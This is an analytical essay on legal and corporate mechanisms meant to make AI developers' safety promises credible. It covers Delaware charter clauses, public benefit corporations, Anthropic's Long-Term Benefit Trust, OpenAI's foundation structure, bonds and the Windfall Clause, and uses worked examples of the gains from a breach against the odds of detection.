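> (d) No amendment, merger or other transaction may remove or weaken this Article without the votes of 85% of the outstanding stock.

Delaware law allows most charter terms to depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by "any person or body", as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect its terms. The company can therefore give the Examiner's score legal effect without amending the charter for each new model.

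Suppose a model scores 65 and the developer secretly continues training. The score is public, but shareholders cannot see the training. An employee may tell them. Otherwise, a shareholder with grounds for suspicion can demand to inspect the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Getting the records may take longer than the training, and they won't reveal a model that the developer never submitted or recorded.

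A pension fund that owns shares in the company can sue over the breach in Delaware's Court of Chancery. A rival that held back in reliance on the promise cannot, because it is not a shareholder. The rival or a campaign group could buy shares, but they would need to do so before the breach, since a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the wrong took place.

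The fund's most useful remedy is a court order to stop training. Executives who defy such an order risk punishment for contempt of court, which may worry them more than a fine that the company pays. Damages are less promising because they would compensate the company for its losses, and a breach that earned it $2 billion may not have caused any. The $3 billion loss in the running example therefore has to come from something other than the charter term, such as a deposit that the company forfeits. A court order instead reduces the gain G. A later order reduces it less, because the company keeps what it has already learned.

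The board would probably argue about definitions. It might say that the later work was "testing" rather than training, that the changes had produced a different model, or that the Examiner had run the test badly. It would struggle to defend itself by arguing that stopping was bad for business. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, but directors have no discretion to do what the charter forbids. If the article had said only "develop AI responsibly", that deference would protect almost any decision they made.

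Directors might also avoid paying damages themselves. A Delaware charter can excuse them from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. The fund would have to persuade the judge that knowingly breaking the charter was bad faith. Such a term does not prevent the judge from ordering the directors to stop.

### Public benefit corporations

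Anthropic and OpenAI have put a different kind of promise in their charters by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Neither purpose contains a test that a model could fail. Anthropic has already changed its wording once, from a 2021 version that referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

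Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It does not specify how much weight to give each. This gives directors more freedom than an ordinary board has. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it was so far above the company's estimated value. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. Such a board may put safety before profit, but it may also put profit first, provided that it has considered both.

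The people the public benefit is supposed to help cannot enforce it, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on that basis. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A 2% stake in an unlisted company worth $500 billion would cost $10 billion, but if the company listed its shares, a foundation with $2 million to invest could qualify. Going public would in this respect make an AI company's mission easier to enforce, even though many people expect it to weaken the company's sense of mission.

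Even when a shareholder qualifies to sue, the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form. The case, Drakes Landing, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash and accepted a rescue deal from two existing lenders, which could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. The deal let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

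The judge dismissed the suit. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain that PBC directors selling control of a company, unlike ordinary directors, do not have to aim only for the best price. The plaintiffs had complained only about money. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the directors won because nobody had alleged that they failed to balance all three interests, not because the record showed that they had balanced them well. A shareholder who accused an AI developer of neglecting safety would at least be making the right kind of claim, but would probably lose if the minutes showed that an informed, disinterested board had discussed safety before deciding to continue.

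Shareholders would also have limited evidence. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but it sets its own standards and need not publish the report or have it audited. The company can also give up its PBC status. Delaware required a supermajority vote for this until 2020, but an ordinary charter amendment is now enough unless the company's charter requires more.

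OpenAI's charter contains a stricter rule, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed the company to restructure in 2025. On safety and security issues, the board may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials won. Directors can no longer defend a decision by saying they were balancing safety against profit. But the rule restricts only their reasons, so they could continue training a dangerous model if they sincerely believed that humanity would be worse off with a less careful company in the lead.

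### How strong the lock must be

The sample clause is worth little if the company can remove it when a model scores 65. With a gain of $2 billion, a loss of $3 billion and a detection chance of 0.8, as before, the company keeps its promise when

(1 − q) × 0.8 × $3 billion ≥ $2 billion

so 1 − q must be at least 2/2.4, or five sixths. The promise holds only if q, the chance that the company lawfully removes it first, is at most one sixth, or about 17%.

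That is the chance over the promise's whole life, so a longer promise needs a stronger lock. If the chance of removal is the same each year, it can be at most about 8.7% a year for a promise that must last two years, and 3.6% for one that must last five. The limit on q also falls as the gain grows, reaching zero at $2.4 billion. Above that, no lock is strong enough by itself.

An ordinary majority rule is unlikely to keep q that low, because the directors and shareholders who could remove the promise would profit from removing it. If founders hold most of the votes, the decision is largely theirs. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's plan for its share listing gives a single share directed by its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on key matters.

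Delaware lets a charter require a larger majority, and only that same majority can repeal the requirement. Under the sample clause, holders of just over 15% of the stock could block a change. Kahan and Rock, in *Corporate Constitutionalism*, explain why shareholders might want to limit their own power in this way. Their example is a defence against takeovers, such as a staggered board, where only some of the directors come up for election each year. A buyer then cannot quickly replace the board, so the directors can hold out for a better price, and shareholders may end up richer for having given up some control in advance.

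The comparison with an AI developer is imperfect because a staggered board still benefits shareholders when a bidder appears, whereas a promise to stop training benefits them mainly by persuading the rival to hold back. Once the rival is persuaded, shareholders may want to remove the promise. If they would all profit from removing it, an 85% majority may be almost as easy to reach as a 51% majority. A supermajority rule therefore lowers q only if enough shareholders want something different from the rest.

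Some institutional investors might oppose letting the developer break its promise. Suppose a fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of its rival, and the breach would earn the developer an extra $2 billion, all of it taken from the rival's profits. The fund would gain $100 million on one holding and lose $100 million on the other, so it has no financial reason to allow the breach and, if it fears an accident, some reason to prevent it. This makes Aggarwal's reliance on such investors more persuasive than a general appeal to good governance. The argument fails if the fund owns no stake in the rival, as may happen when the rival is private or foreign.

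High thresholds also make sensible changes difficult. Many small shareholders never vote, so a listed company might not reach 85% even to replace a test that had become useless. The charter could let the Examiner update the test, but the company would then have a reason to seek a lenient Examiner. A court might also undo a commitment that shareholders made earlier. Kahan and Rock ask when changed circumstances would justify this, and any chance of it happening is part of q.

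A company can sometimes escape its charter without amending it, for instance by merging into a new company whose charter lacks the promise. The sample clause therefore covers mergers and companies that the developer controls. OpenAI's charter has similar protection for one special class of its stock, covering changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The Delaware attorney general will also receive advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Advance notice gives an official time to object but does not by itself allow the official to block a change.

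Outsiders who want to estimate q have to read the charter. *Why Charters* (2025) observes that companies file their charters publicly, but that Delaware makes them hard to obtain. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had to use a copy obtained from the state to determine what votes it would take to change the terms of the company's trust. A developer that wants rivals to rely on its promise can publish the whole charter.

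A charter can also require consent from the holder of a class of stock that carries no claim on the profits. That holder would gain nothing from the $2 billion breach, so q would depend mostly on who the holder is and who can replace them.

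## Giving an independent body power over the board

A company that wants someone to hold it to its promises can give voting power to people who gain nothing when it breaks them. Anthropic has given such power to a group of trustees, and OpenAI has given it to a nonprofit foundation. Each body chooses directors, who hire and supervise the company's managers, so its influence over any particular decision is indirect.

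### Why people without a stake can be easier to trust

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits are common in some industries and rare in others because customers sometimes cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed people in a distant country never sees the food arrive, so a business could keep the money. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cheat. However, Hansmann found that most American states put few resources into enforcing this rule.

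Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned the idea into a model in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). An entrepreneur sells a product at a price fixed in advance, and only afterwards chooses its quality, x, which no contract can specify. Quality costs c(x) to produce. The entrepreneur also bears a personal cost b, such as guilt, for each unit by which quality falls short. An owner keeps every dollar saved by skimping, and therefore raises quality until the cost of one more unit equals the guilt it would spare:

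c′(x) = b

The head of a nonprofit can enjoy the surplus only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours. A dollar of surplus is then worth only d dollars to that person, where d is less than 1, and quality rises until

c′(x) = b/d

If d is one half, the head of the nonprofit keeps improving the product until the last unit of quality costs twice what an owner would have spent on it. Customers foresee this and pay more. The higher price can make founding a nonprofit worthwhile even for a self-interested entrepreneur.

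The same reasoning applies to a promise to stop training. In the earlier example, a company would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise and lose $3 billion if caught, so with a 0.5 chance of detection it would come out $500 million ahead on average. Suppose Anthropic were that company. Each of its seven founders owns about 3.2% of its ordinary shares after its stock market listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all of the $500 million went to holders of those shares, each founder would gain $16 million, or about $3 million after giving away 80%, as the founders have pledged to do with their wealth. A trustee who owned no shares would gain nothing, so even a mild dislike of breaking promises would be enough to make that trustee keep the promise.

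But a trustee without shares also has no financial reason to fear the penalty. If the chance of detection rises to 0.8, breaking the promise costs the company $400 million on average, and the trustee loses none of that. Only b affects the trustee's decision. Trustees who care little about safety will not defend the promise, however large the penalty, so it matters a great deal who is chosen.

Colin Mayer, an economist at Oxford, proposed a version for ordinary companies in *Firm Commitment* (2013). A company would state its values and appoint a board of trustees to make sure the directors kept to them. The directors would still run the business. Mayer would also give more votes to shareholders who commit to holding their shares for longer, since someone who can sell next week has little reason to care whether a promise holds in five years.

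### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has the longest experience with this kind of control. Foundations there own or control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but 77% of its votes. These foundations have no owners and must use their income for the purposes in their charters, which often include both looking after the company and funding research.

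Studies have generally found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, although economists once expected them to do badly because nobody at the top profits personally from running them well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than companies under other kinds of ownership, and borrowed less. Thomsen's group at Copenhagen Business School has estimated that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

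The gap in survival probably exaggerates the effect of ownership. Founders tend to give a company to a foundation once it has succeeded, so weak companies rarely become foundation-owned. The companies in these comparisons also chose their owners rather than being assigned them at random.

Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. They followed 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each company was from the board of the foundation that owned it. Companies with greater separation did better economically. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that separation makes trustees look at the company as an outside owner would.

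These results show that a company can prosper for decades under people who do not personally profit from it, which answers the objection that the structure is unworkable. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because profit and survival don't measure whether a company kept a costly promise to outsiders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's most dramatic use of its power, in 2025, came in a commercial dispute. The foundation wanted a faster overhaul of the board after the company had lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. The episode shows that a foundation can replace a board, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation was acting to protect its investment.

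### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no investment in the company. The trust is meant to influence Anthropic's directors at what the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "key junctures", when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. It is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell, but which lets them elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors they could elect was to increase gradually. It has since reached a majority of the board, at least formally.

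Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in late 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record, and its prospectus described a new set of share classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out what each does:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None on general matters |
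| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes the trust's directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On certain special matters |

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more Class A stock. The founders decide by majority how to use it, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore control the vote. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

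The board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors by itself. Class A and Class F holders together elect three more, so the founders in effect choose them. Accounts of the seventh seat differ. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* says the trust fills it, which would let the trust appoint four of the seven directors. According to a more detailed account in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

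The founders can therefore keep anyone they distrust out of the deciding seat, although they cannot fill it themselves. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", a category meant for companies with a dominant owner. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominating committee. The exemption has thus let the founders limit the trust's power.

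The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can give advice and elect or remove directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive, stop a training run or delay a release. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority".

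### How the trust can be dissolved

From the start, Anthropic let its shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. The company called this a failsafe because the structure was an experiment. Critics on internet forums objected that because Anthropic had not published the terms, nobody could tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Some worried that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to help overrule it.

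*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter shortly before the listing and found no provision that would let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. Any provision for dissolving the trust without its consent would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing changed who could threaten the trust. Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which do not vote on general matters. According to NPR, all seven founders must approve dissolving the trust, as must a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that in a fight over safety, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way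 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both assume that the founders would need the employees' help, which implies that the Class F share is not enough to decide the vote.

The requirement that all seven founders agree could be a strong safeguard or a weak one. In the earlier example, the promise held only if q, the chance that the company lawfully removes it first, was no more than one sixth. Suppose that removing the trust would also remove the promise, and that other shareholders would vote for whatever is profitable. If each founder independently had a 77% chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven would agree is 0.77⁷, or about 16%, which is just under the one-sixth limit.

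But the founders are unlikely to decide independently. They left OpenAI together and, according to The Straits Times, have stayed united since. If they always voted the same way, q would be 77%, and the expected loss from breaking the promise would fall to 0.23 × 0.8 × $3 billion = $552 million, far less than the $2 billion gain. The safeguard depends on at least one founder being willing to hold out against the other six.

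### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and the results of its safety tests are ambiguous. The trustees want two more months of testing. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release the model now because a competitor is about to release its own.

The trustees cannot order the delay, so they ask the three directors they elected to propose it to the board. Two of these directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, currently make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they are well placed to argue for it. If all three support the delay and the three directors the founders chose oppose it, the seventh director decides.

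If that director supports the delay, the board can impose it and could dismiss Amodei if he refused. The founders could then avoid the delay only by dissolving the trust, which would take a shareholder vote and a public argument about safety. This might take two months, in which case the trustees would have got their delay anyway.

If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees are outvoted and cannot change the result on their own. They can replace their own three directors, but those directors already agree with them, and the trustees cannot remove the seventh without the nominating committee's consent.

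The seat might also be empty. Before the listing, the trust had the right to elect four directors on its own, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. In early October, loops found that the trust had still not replaced him. This left the board split three to three, and under the charter at the time the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had gone about five months without using its right to a majority. If the tie-breaking rule remained after the listing, the founders could win many disputes by not agreeing on a seventh director.

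The trust had been slow before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had already criticized it because it had not replaced two trustees months after they left, or filled another board seat. If the trust takes five months to fill a seat, it would struggle to intervene in a decision that takes a few weeks.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company has delayed a model. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos after tests showed how well the model could find and exploit flaws in software, and it did not release a related model for general use, with extra safeguards, until June. Gadinis credits the delay partly to agreement between the trust and the founders, but notes that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. The episode is good evidence of what the founders wanted that spring but little evidence of the trust's strength, which would have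 mattered only if the founders had opposed the delay.

Amodei said at the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The prospectus warns investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and ordinary shareholders can do little to stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that these shareholders have to trust seven people to do the right thing for humanity. Their weakness gives a safety promise some protection, because a hedge fund cannot buy enough votes to force a release. But it moves the risk to the founders, who could also profit from a release, since each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion.

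The balance should shift when the founders leave. The Class F share will eventually expire, and the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the directors it has chosen include a founder of Netflix and the head of Novartis. Mowshowitz's doubt is about b, the only thing that motivates a trustee who has no stake. These people may care about safety as much as any specialist does, but the trust has not yet taken a public stand by which anyone could judge it.

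### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's old board had much more formal power than Anthropic's trust, but it still lost. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, had no duty to increase investors' profits, and could dismiss the chief executive at any time. No shareholder vote could overrule them, so q was close to zero by the measure used so far.

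On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them owned equity in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

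The directors never explained in detail what Altman had done, which made it hard for anyone outside to support them. Safety concerns were reportedly part of their reason for firing him (Fortune, 2026). A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The crisis was therefore not a clear case of a board trying to enforce a safety promise.

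It does show that a right to dismiss managers is worth little if the staff can take the company's value elsewhere. The directors could keep their legal power only over a company that had lost its staff. Employees with valuable shares have a strong reason to resist a safety decision that would cost the company money, and a competitor with enough computing power can make their threat to leave believable. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so its trustees could face the same pressure even if nobody dissolved the trust.

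Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told them it could not. His answer may have reassured investors, but it might not reassure a rival relying on Anthropic's promises, because part of the difference is that Anthropic's trustees have less power to act suddenly.

### OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation

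In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they enforce the rule that a charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The officials' objections evidently had more effect than those of Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI and had separately sued over its move away from its original mission. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to halt the restructuring while his case continued.

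When OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the stock and the right to elect and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for several commitments. OpenAI agreed that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security, and that its Safety and Security Committee would stay under the foundation. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

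| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the company | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Directors it chooses | Three, and it nominates a fourth | All |
| Direct power to stop a release | None | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Main threat to its independence | Founders and shareholders can dissolve it | Its directors mostly also served on the company's board |
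| Outside enforcer | The company and some shareholders | Two attorneys general |

In the same dispute over two more months of testing, OpenAI's committee could order the delay without winning a vote on the company's board. If Altman ignored the order, the foundation could replace the directors, who could replace him. On paper, this is a much stronger position than Anthropic's trustees have.

The weak point is that the foundation and the company started with almost the same board. At the time of the recapitalisation, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also serve on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to raise that number to two. Directors who had approved a release for the company would then decide, as foundation directors, whether to let the committee stop it. The Danish evidence that companies do better when their foundation is more separate from them is a reason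 to want more separation here, although it concerns economic performance.

The foundation also profits when the company does. Its 26% share of a $2 billion gain from breaking a promise would be $520 million. The foundation's directors could not keep the money, but they could spend it on curing diseases, and well-meaning people may find that more tempting than a bonus. The committee also has explicit power to halt releases, but it is less clear that it could stop the company from training a dangerous model or using one internally.

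The attorneys general, who have no stake in the company, can enforce the undertakings, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such enforcer. It is still unclear how strictly the attorneys general will enforce them. California's suit over the Hugging Face incident shows that its attorney general is willing to confront the company, but the suit is based on other laws and may never test the undertakings.

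### To whom the trustees answer

Trustees who can't be removed make a company's promise more durable, but nobody can stop them if they do harm. The law professor Jesse Fried cites the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as an example. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments. Fried told Fortune that the board members "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to Unilever. He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that nobody would copy it.

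Unilever's shareholders bore that cost, but they had invested in a company that had agreed to the arrangement. A mistaken decision by an AI developer's trustees could affect many more people. Trustees might block a useful medical model because of a far-fetched risk, or approve a dangerous model because they misunderstood the tests.

Anthropic's trustees answer mostly to one another. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, but it has no legal beneficiaries, so no member of the public can sue the trustees for neglecting that purpose. The trust agreement gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, who are the parties the trust is supposed to restrain. They have little reason to sue trustees who never object to anything, though they might sue trustees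 who are too strict.

The power to remove trustees is better given to someone with no stake in the company than to shareholders. If shareholders held it, the trustees would be accountable to people who profit from breaking the promise. In Denmark, a public authority supervises the foundations that own businesses and can remove trustees who neglect their duties. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI have a looser version of the same role. A company could voluntarily provide for such a supervisor in its trust agreement, perhaps by letting a court replace trustees who leave a board seat empty for more than 60 days.

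Outsiders see little of what these bodies do. When the trust appointed Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board in 2025, its chair praised his leadership experience and philanthropy, as Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports. The announcement did not indicate how Hastings would judge a dangerous model. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention that the trust had chosen him, so loops inferred this by elimination. In October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and loops could not rule out that the voting agreement specifies how the trust must vote.

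Gadinis expects the stock market listing to help, since investors will ask questions and the company will want to answer them. Most of those questions will probably be about money, but a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's promises would want to know how often the trustees had asked for a delay and whether they got it. Silence could mean that the trustees agreed with every decision, that they objected in private and won, or that they objected and lost. The trust could show which is true by publishing, perhaps a year late and without technical details, each time it advised against a decision and what the board then did.

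## Contracts, bonds and undertakings that make a breach costly

Besides using charter terms and trustees to make a promise harder to remove, a company can hand over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the promise. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson called such an asset a hostage, after the relatives rulers once gave up to guarantee treaties.

Good security for a promise is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. In Williamson's illustration, a king who must hand over one of his daughters as a hostage should choose the ugly princess, because he loves her as much as the others but the enemy will be less tempted to keep her. Cash is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, so whoever would receive a company's forfeited money should not also decide whether the company broke its promise.

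Hostages can fail in other ways, as Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem*. During a civil war in twelfth-century England, John Marshall gave his second son, William, to King Stephen as a guarantee, and Stephen took his army elsewhere. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the "hammer and anvil" to make more sons. The guarantee failed because John was willing to lose William and Stephen could not bring himself to kill him.

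### How large a bond must be

A bond is money or another asset that a company forfeits if it breaks its promise. In the earlier example, with a gain G of $2 billion, a loss L of $3 billion, a detection chance p of 0.5 and no lawful way out, breaking the promise paid. If the company also puts up a bond of K, it keeps the promise when

p · (L + K) ≥ G, which means K ≥ G/p − L

The bond must therefore be at least $2 billion/0.5 − $3 billion = $1 billion. The sum grows quickly as detection gets worse:

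| Chance of detection | Total loss needed to deter a $2 billion breach | Bond needed on top of the existing $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $2.5 billion | None |
| 0.5 | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.25 | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1 | $20 billion | $17 billion |

A bond costs the company money even if it keeps its word. Suppose the company could earn 10% a year by investing the money in its business, but the deposit pays only 4%. A $1 billion bond then costs it $60 million a year, and a $17 billion bond costs about $1 billion a year. A company whose breach would be hard to detect could save a great deal by letting inspectors in, because a smaller bond would then be enough to deter a breach.

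No bond can exceed what the company owns. If everything it could lose is worth W and its chance of getting caught is p, the promise fails whenever the gain from breaking it, G, is greater than p · W. A company worth $30 billion with a 0.1 chance of getting caught cannot credibly promise to forgo a gain of more than $3 billion, even if it stakes everything. This is a serious limit for a developer whose next model might be worth more than the whole company is today.

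The company could partly solve this problem by staking its own shares instead of cash. A 5% stake is worth $1.5 billion when the company is worth $30 billion, and $50 billion if a successful model raises the company's value to $1 trillion. The bond would then grow with the temptation to breach, although the share price might fall when the breach became public.

The strength of the commitment also depends on who can release the company from it. Suppose the $1 billion bond would go to the rival that held back. The rival can expect $500 million from a breach, so it might agree to cancel the promise for somewhat more than that, and both firms would go back to racing. Schelling's house seller could undo the buyer's bet in the same way. If the promise is meant to protect the public, the bond needs a holder that cannot sell its consent, such as a trust whose terms forbid the sale.

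A court might refuse to enforce a large bond, because contract law traditionally lets the parties agree in advance on compensation but not on a punishment. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) describes a recent exception in Delaware, which now permits penalty clauses in merger agreements, but that exception doesn't cover a promise to stop training. A rival that held back could at least show that the breach cost it money, whereas a trust acting for the public would find it harder to justify $1 billion as compensation. The trust may therefore have the weakest case in court, even though it is the holder least likely to sell its consent.

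### The Windfall Clause

AI developers could also contract to donate part of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity, as O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose in *The Windfall Clause*. The donations would become large only if a company's annual profit exceeded 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned that much.

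The clause works like an income tax, with a higher rate for each band of profit:

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in that band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2% of GWP would owe 1% of the profit in the second band and 20% in the third. That comes to 0.01 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profit. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

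A company might agree to this because the promise is cheap while success is unlikely. A shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues' *The Windfall Clause* (2019), supposes that a developer has a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion and would then owe $488 billion every year. It puts the expected cost at signing at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance were 20%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, so companies have most reason to sign before anyone knows which of them will succeed.

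The right to sue belongs to the distributor, a fund or charity that would receive and spend the money. American courts have traditionally enforced promises to donate to charity even if the donor gets nothing in return, though California and New York require that the charity or someone else has acted on the promise. Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge such a decision by its expected cost at the time, and that shareholders would have only about three years from signing to challenge it. The 2019 paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that did not make them excessive when the company granted them.

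A developer might try to evade the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to count the profits of the whole group. It might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller. They are less confident that the clause would hold against a company that defies the law. Any company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court, but they admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

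*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, argues that a company could profit from a breach even if English courts worked normally. If the developer refuses to pay, the most a court would order it to pay is the amount it already owes plus legal fees. Suppose it owes $488 billion and has a 70% chance of losing in court. Refusing costs it about $342 billion on average, plus the fees, so it saves up to $146 billion. In the running example's terms, L is barely larger than G, so a breach is worthwhile unless enforcement is nearly certain.

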